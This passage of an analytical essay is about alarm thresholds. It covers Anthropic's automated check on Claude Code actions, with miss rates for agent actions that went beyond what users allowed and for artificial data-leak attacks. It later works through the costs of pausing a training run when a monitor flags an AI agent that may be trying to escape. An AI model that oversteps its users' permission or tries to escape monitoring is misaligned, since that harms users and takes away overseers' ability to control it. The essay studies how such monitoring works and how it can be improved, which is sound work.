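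The original version had two stages. A quick filter erred on the side of blocking, and a slower stage reasoned about whatever the filter had flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, or from about 850 needless blocks to 40. But on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The second stage reasoned more carefully than the first but had no new evidence, because both read the same text.

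In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes to a program hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the program's history.

The share of dangerous actions that the check misses varies enormously between tests.

| Test of the automated check | Cases | Share missed |
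|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went too far, original version | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, original version | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | not given | 7% |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests, outside test | 128 | 81% |

The last result comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of an independent stress test. Many of the risky changes in the test were file edits, which the classifier doesn't examine inside the user's project. The 81% therefore includes gaps in coverage as well as the classifier's mistakes. The test cases were also chosen because it was hard to tell what the user had allowed, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday work. It does suggest that the check is much weaker when permission is unclear than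 when a command is obviously dangerous.

The check did far better than people on the obviously dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, and the testers rejected only 6 of the 116 it missed, so asking people about every command as well would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. That comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

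Most of the check's blocks may still be false. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions would produce about 8 correct blocks and 40 false ones, so 17% of blocks would be correct. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the check is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of 25-action sessions would include a block even if no action were dangerous.

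These false alarms do little harm because they go to the agent first. When the system blocks an action, it instructs Claude to look for a safer way to do the task, which usually takes one more attempt. The system asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. It can therefore use a more sensitive threshold than a system that interrupts a person every time, and the few requests that reach the user are more likely to deserve attention.

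Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It admits that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every command carefully, but its own study suggests that few people do so, especially after 50 requests.

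## Do higher stakes or penalties justify more false alarms?

Higher stakes justify more false alarms only if each one takes little effort to handle, people keep responding, and the response itself is safe. If a needless response could be as disastrous as a miss, responding requires strong evidence, however high the stakes. Fines for missed incidents can also lead organisations to send the police so many weak reports that the police overlook the strong ones. The evidence on whether banks do this is mixed. Even a correct report can give the police nothing to act on, as recent child-abuse reports from AI companies show.

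### Six actions compared

| Action | Cost of acting needlessly | Cost of a miss | Who bears each cost | Can it be undone? | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a guard to a nuclear site's fence | A few minutes of the guard's time | Theft or sabotage of nuclear material | The site; the public | Yes | Minutes |
| Call a nurse to a bedside | A minute or two away from other patients | Injury or death | The nurse and other patients; the patient | Yes, except for the lost time | Seconds to minutes |
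| Pause an AI experiment | Lost computing time and a delay | A break-in at another company, or worse | The developer; mostly outsiders | Yes | Minutes to hours |
| Ban an account | A harmless user loses access | An attacker keeps getting help | The user; the victims | Usually, on appeal | Hours to days |
| Report a user to the police | Questioning, arrest, loss of privacy | An attack that police might have stopped | The user; the victims | No | Unknown, from hours to months |
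| Launch nuclear missiles | A nuclear war | Loss of weapons, and perhaps of the ability to respond | Both countries, and others | No | Minutes |

In every row except the last, the people who bear the burden of a needless action are mostly not the ones who suffer from a miss. A developer that pauses its own experiment bears the delay, while outsiders bear much of the harm if the experiment continues. The developer will therefore tend to want more evidence before pausing than would be best for everyone overall. When an AI company considers calling the police, the main harms from a needless call and from a missed incident both fall on other people.

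The cost rule converts a judgement about these costs into the minimum probability of an incident that makes an action worthwhile. The ratios below are invented.

| Action | How bad a miss is, compared with acting needlessly | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Send a guard to the fence | 100,000 times as bad | 0.001% |
| Call a nurse | 1,000 times as bad | 0.1% |
| Pause one coding agent | 1,000 times as bad | 0.1% |
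| Pause the training of a company's largest model | 20 times as bad | 5% |
| Ban an account | 4 times as bad | 20% |
| Report a user to police who check their records first | 50 times as bad | 2% |
| Report a user to police who send armed officers | 5 times as bad | 17% |
| Launch nuclear missiles | A thousandth as bad | 99.9% |

The highest and lowest probabilities both come from nuclear security, so knowing that a situation is "nuclear" or "high-stakes" is little help in setting a threshold. The same action can also need different thresholds, as in the two rows on police reports. Someone whose ratios differed from these by a factor of ten would still send a guard on a faint suspicion and launch missiles only when nearly certain.

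### Does a catastrophic miss justify any number of false alarms?

Some misses would be so terrible that any number of false alarms may seem acceptable. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule favours an alarm whenever the probability of an incident exceeds one in a million. Nuclear sites apply this reasoning to their fence alarms, and it works there because an operator can check each alarm on camera in about 30 seconds.

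High stakes don't justify frequent false alarms when each false alarm also causes serious harm. Suppose a gas leak at a chemical plant would kill 5,000 people in the nearby city, and evacuating the city in time would save them, but each evacuation kills 5 people through traffic accidents and interrupted medical care. Evacuating saves more lives than it takes only if the chance of a leak is above 0.1%. If only one alarm in 10,000 is real, evacuating every time would kill ten times as many people as it saved.

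The argument also assumes that people keep responding to alarms. In the million-event example, a team that could check 500 alarms found at least 60 incidents with the strict setting, but about 5 with the sensitive setting if it picked alarms at random. If each incident were a thousand times more harmful, the team would still find the same number, and the harm from the extra incidents it missed with the sensitive setting would be a thousand times greater. High stakes are a good reason to hire more analysts or rank the alarms, but they don't justify adding more alarms until one of those is done.

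Finally, acting on an alarm has to be safe. A launch in response to a false missile warning could start the war that the warning system is meant to prevent. The cost rule depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other, so if weapons became ten times more destructive and made both errors ten times worse, the required probability would stay the same. Smaller responses can be dangerous too. For example, the drug warnings that were nearly impossible to override delayed treatment.

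Estimates of catastrophic harm are also easy to inflate, because nobody can measure the damage from a disaster that has never happened. Someone who assumes it would be ten times worse can justify an alarm threshold about ten times lower. Someone who wants fewer alarms can justify a higher threshold by exaggerating the harm of a pause.

### Cheap first steps

The best reply to these objections is that people can first respond to an alarm with a small step that is easy to undo. Such a step needs little evidence, and it can give them time to find out whether a harsher one is necessary.

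Suppose a monitor flags an AI agent in a training run, and there is a 1% chance that the agent is trying to escape. A half-hour pause would waste $2,000, scrapping the run would waste $5 million, and an escape would do $10 million of damage. By the cost rule, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of an escape attempt is above 0.02%, and scrapping the run is worthwhile if it is above 33%. Staff should therefore pause the run and examine the logs. If the logs raise the probability to 60%, they should scrap the run, and if the logs lower it to 0.01%, they should resume. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts works roughly this way.

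This is a strong case for sensitive alarms, but it has limits. A pause is useful only if somebody investigates during it, and a hundred needless pauses a day would waste $200,000 and exhaust the investigators. Some emergencies, such as a stopped heart, leave no time for a preliminary step.

A step can also be harder to undo than it looks. The bomber crews who started their engines during the false warning of June 1980 could switch them off, but an opponent who saw the engines running might have thought the crews were preparing to attack. Restoring a banned account is easy, but a dangerous user may have opened another one after the ban, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

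### How fines can make reports less useful

An organisation with little to lose from a missed incident may not take even an easy first step. Governments sometimes try to change this by fining organisations that fail to report a crime. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, shows that such fines can leave the police with less information.

His example is money laundering, in which criminals disguise where their money came from. Banks have to watch for suspicious transfers and report them to the government, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. If the government successfully prosecutes laundering that a bank didn't report, it fines the bank. Banks have also reported innocent customers, including the former US presidential candidate Bob Dole, but the government doesn't fine them for that.

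In the model, which Takáts (2006) set out in an earlier version of the paper, a bank that has examined a transfer reports it when

$$p \times I \times F > c$$

Here *p* is the probability that the transfer is laundering, *I* is the chance that the government would uncover it without a report, *F* is the fine, and *c* is the cost of filing a report. The condition omits the harm that laundering does to society, so the bank's threshold depends on what a miss would cost the bank. A large enough fine makes it worth reporting transfers that are almost certainly innocent.

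Suppose the million events in the earlier example are bank transfers, 100 of which are money laundering. A report costs $100 to file, and the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering. The bank uses the same detector as before, with bell curves of equal width, and chooses the threshold that costs it least. The police can investigate 500 reports and can't tell strong ones from weak ones.

| Fine for each unreported case | Reports | Real cases among them | Real cases the police find |
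|---|---|---|---|
| $110,000 | about 160 | 60 | 60 |
| $1.25 million | about 1,080 | 81 | about 37 |
| $26 million | about 10,100 | 95 | about 5 |

The highest fine makes the bank's reports more complete, but the police find far fewer criminals.

In Takáts's own, simpler model, the bank sees either a suspicious or an unsuspicious signal for each transfer. If the fine is very low, the bank doesn't monitor transfers. With a moderate fine, it monitors them and reports only the suspicious ones. With a very high fine, it reports everything, which gives the government no more information than reporting nothing. Prosecutions rise and then fall back as fines increase. At that point society is worse off than with no fines, because the bank has paid for monitoring and paperwork that had no benefit.

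The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm justifies more government investigation, which makes the government more likely to catch a bank that failed to report. If that chance doubles, the fine has to halve to keep the bank's reporting threshold the same. A government that responds to higher stakes by raising both investigation and fines may therefore lead banks to report too much.

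If filing a report costs a bank much less than monitoring, there may be no fine that works well, because any fine high enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything. Takáts therefore proposes charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. He also suggests a period without fines for banks that have reported well.

These results depend on the assumption that a report can't convey how strongly the bank suspects a transfer. If banks graded their reports honestly, the police could start with the strongest, and the extra weak reports would do much less damage. But a bank that fears a fine has a reason to grade a doubtful transfer as highly suspicious.

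### What banks' reports show

Takáts found that the American figures up to 2004 fitted his model. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency that collects the reports, increased its fines for failures to report from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The decline is only weak evidence that fines reduced prosecutions, because it began before FinCEN issued its first fine for failing to report, although other penalties were already rising. Prosecutors may also have changed their priorities, especially after the attacks of September 2001.

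A more careful study, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), found no loss of quality. It compared Italian banks inspected in 2012 and 2013 with similar uninspected banks, before and after the inspections. Inspected banks filed about 18% more reports. The Italian authority that receives the reports rated their risk, and high-risk and low-risk reports rose by similar amounts, so the high-risk share hardly changed. The increase came mainly from banks that the authorities had reprimanded, fined or otherwise acted against.

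This is good evidence that pressure on banks doesn't always produce useless reports, but it doesn't refute Takáts's model, which also predicts more useful reports when pressure rises from a low level. The inspections didn't test very large fines, and the authorities didn't choose banks at random. Gara and colleagues also found that banks rated more of their own reports as high-risk after an inspection, but the authority saw no such improvement. The banks may have wanted to look more diligent, which makes it hard to rely on their own ratings.

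dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a gloomier conclusion from Italian data for 2009 to 2012. Italy had just asked banks to use more judgement and fewer fixed rules, partly to reduce needless reports. The data suggested that false reports had probably increased instead. Misses probably fell, but the researchers inferred this from a theoretical model and couldn't observe it. The two Italian studies may both be right, since a system can produce too many weak reports even if the extra ones after an inspection are no weaker than the rest.

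American banks and other businesses now file far more reports than they did when Takáts wrote. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Reports of all kinds to FinCEN prompted 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, opened in 2025, and suspicious-activity reports accounted for most of those. But in 88.6% of the IRS's new cases, somebody had filed at least one report linked to the main suspect.

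Investigators therefore seem to use the reports more as an archive than as alarms. They usually begin with a suspect and search for reports that banks have filed on that person. Extra reports do less harm in an archive, because a search for one name leaves out reports about other people. The burden falls more on the banks that write the reports and on innocent customers, who lose privacy.

Critics and defenders both tend to overstate their evidence. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates how many IRS investigations began with a report and concludes that the system doesn't work. But most of the 28.7 million are automatic reports of large cash transactions, which require no suspicion, and the 275 covers only the IRS. A fairer comparison would be one IRS investigation for roughly every 17,500 suspicious-activity reports,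 which is still very few. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for banks, found that police followed up about 4% of more than 640,000 reports from 2017. That figure doesn't measure the reports' precision, because a report that nobody followed up may have described a real crime. On the other side, FinCEN cites the FBI's arrests of 5,957 people linked to reports, but doesn't say how many arrests depended on those reports.

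Congress told the Justice Department to supply arrest and conviction rates connected with suspicious-activity reports, but GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the department hadn't, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. Without those rates, regulators can't tell which reports they could do without. GAO reported that doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut the number of reports by 21% in 2018, but law enforcement agencies feared losing useful intelligence.

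American policy has nevertheless begun to favour fewer, better reports. When the government issued new guidance in October 2025, a Treasury official said that reports should not be "overwhelming the system with noise". In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would let banks concentrate on higher-risk activity.

### Child-abuse reports from AI companies

American law requires online companies to report child abuse to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, runs the CyberTipline and passes the reports on to the police. Van Dort notes that the largest companies face fines of up to $850,000 for failing to report, and that the fines increase for repeat violations.

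The tipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC marked more than 53,000 of them as urgent, or about one in 400. NCMEC can handle this volume of reports partly because people share the same images repeatedly. Only 48% of the images that companies sent in 2025 were unique. Staff label an image once and software recognises later copies, which leaves staff more time for new material that may show a child in current danger.

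A broader duty to report has produced many more reports of serious crimes. In 2024 the REPORT Act extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which adults approach children online for sex. Reports of trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, and reports of enticement rose by 158% to 1.4 million. More than 800 of the enticement reports involved an offender who had travelled to meet a child. NCMEC believes the trafficking figures now give a more realistic picture of the crime, though a rise in reports doesn't show how many children the police protected.

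NCMEC recorded an even faster rise in reports linked to generative AI, from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million of these reports after scanning data for training its models, so the rise doesn't necessarily reflect a surge in AI-generated abuse. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* reports that all 380,000 of Amazon's submissions in the first half of 2025 were matches with known abuse images, and that none involved AI-generated material. The reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI", and Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn found that companies meant different things when they ticked it.

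Amazon's reports contained no information about an offender or victim that police could use. Many were probably correct, so they weren't false alarms in the usual sense, but they needed no action from the police. Scanning the data was still worthwhile if it kept abuse images out of the models. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it didn't have the details police would need and used a separate channel so these reports wouldn't dilute its others. The separate channel probably limited the harm to investigations, but it didn't stop the public from misreading the totals.

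Other AI companies also sent incomplete reports. More than half of those from xAI, Character Technologies and Invoke AI lacked enough information to show where the offence had happened. NCMEC tells companies when their reports consistently lack substance, and it saw significant improvements from Amazon's AI division and xAI in early 2026. These figures don't show that fear of fines caused the poor reports, which is the explanation Takáts's model would suggest. Feedback may have been enough to improve them.

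### Should AI companies have to report threats?

The case for a legal duty is strongest where a company's interests differ from the public's. A company that reports its users may lose customers to a competitor that promises not to, while the victims of an attack it could have reported bear almost all of the harm. A duty would apply to every competitor and would stop managers from privately choosing a very high threshold, as critics accuse OpenAI of doing before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Italian inspections and the REPORT Act both suggest that legal pressure can get companies to make reports they otherwise wouldn't.

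But reports of threats are harder to sort than reports of abuse images. Software can match an image against a list of known ones, and possessing such an image is usually a crime in itself. A violent conversation may be fiction, anger or a plan, and somebody has to predict what the user will do. A reporting system for threats would lack much of what makes the CyberTipline workable.

The effect of a duty would depend heavily on what triggers it. The independent tipline that Van Dort proposes could receive everything that companies' algorithms flag as a serious threat. Reviewing the 50,000 cases a month in the earlier example would take about 50 full-time reviewers, whether they worked for the company or the tipline. Independent reviewers might make better decisions about difficult cases, but they would receive the private conversations of 600,000 people a year from a single company. OpenAI,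 which has people review cases first, made about 200 referrals in three months.

Requiring a human review before each report would limit the number of reports and work somewhat like Takáts's reporting fee, because every report would take staff time. Lawmakers could require each report to include the surrounding conversation, the chatbot's replies and the reasons for concern, so that police could sort strong cases from weak ones. A large fine for every attacker a company failed to report would encourage it to report anyone who might be dangerous. Fining a company for ignoring its own reviewers or having no proper review process would put less pressure on it to over-report.

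If a company has to report only what it already knows, it has a reason not to look. The child-abuse law creates this incentive because it doesn't require companies to search for material. In Takáts's model, a bank that doesn't monitor its customers can still be fined, which gives it a reason to watch them. Lawmakers could likewise require AI companies to monitor conversations for threats, but that would put every user under surveillance, including the great majority who will never threaten anyone.
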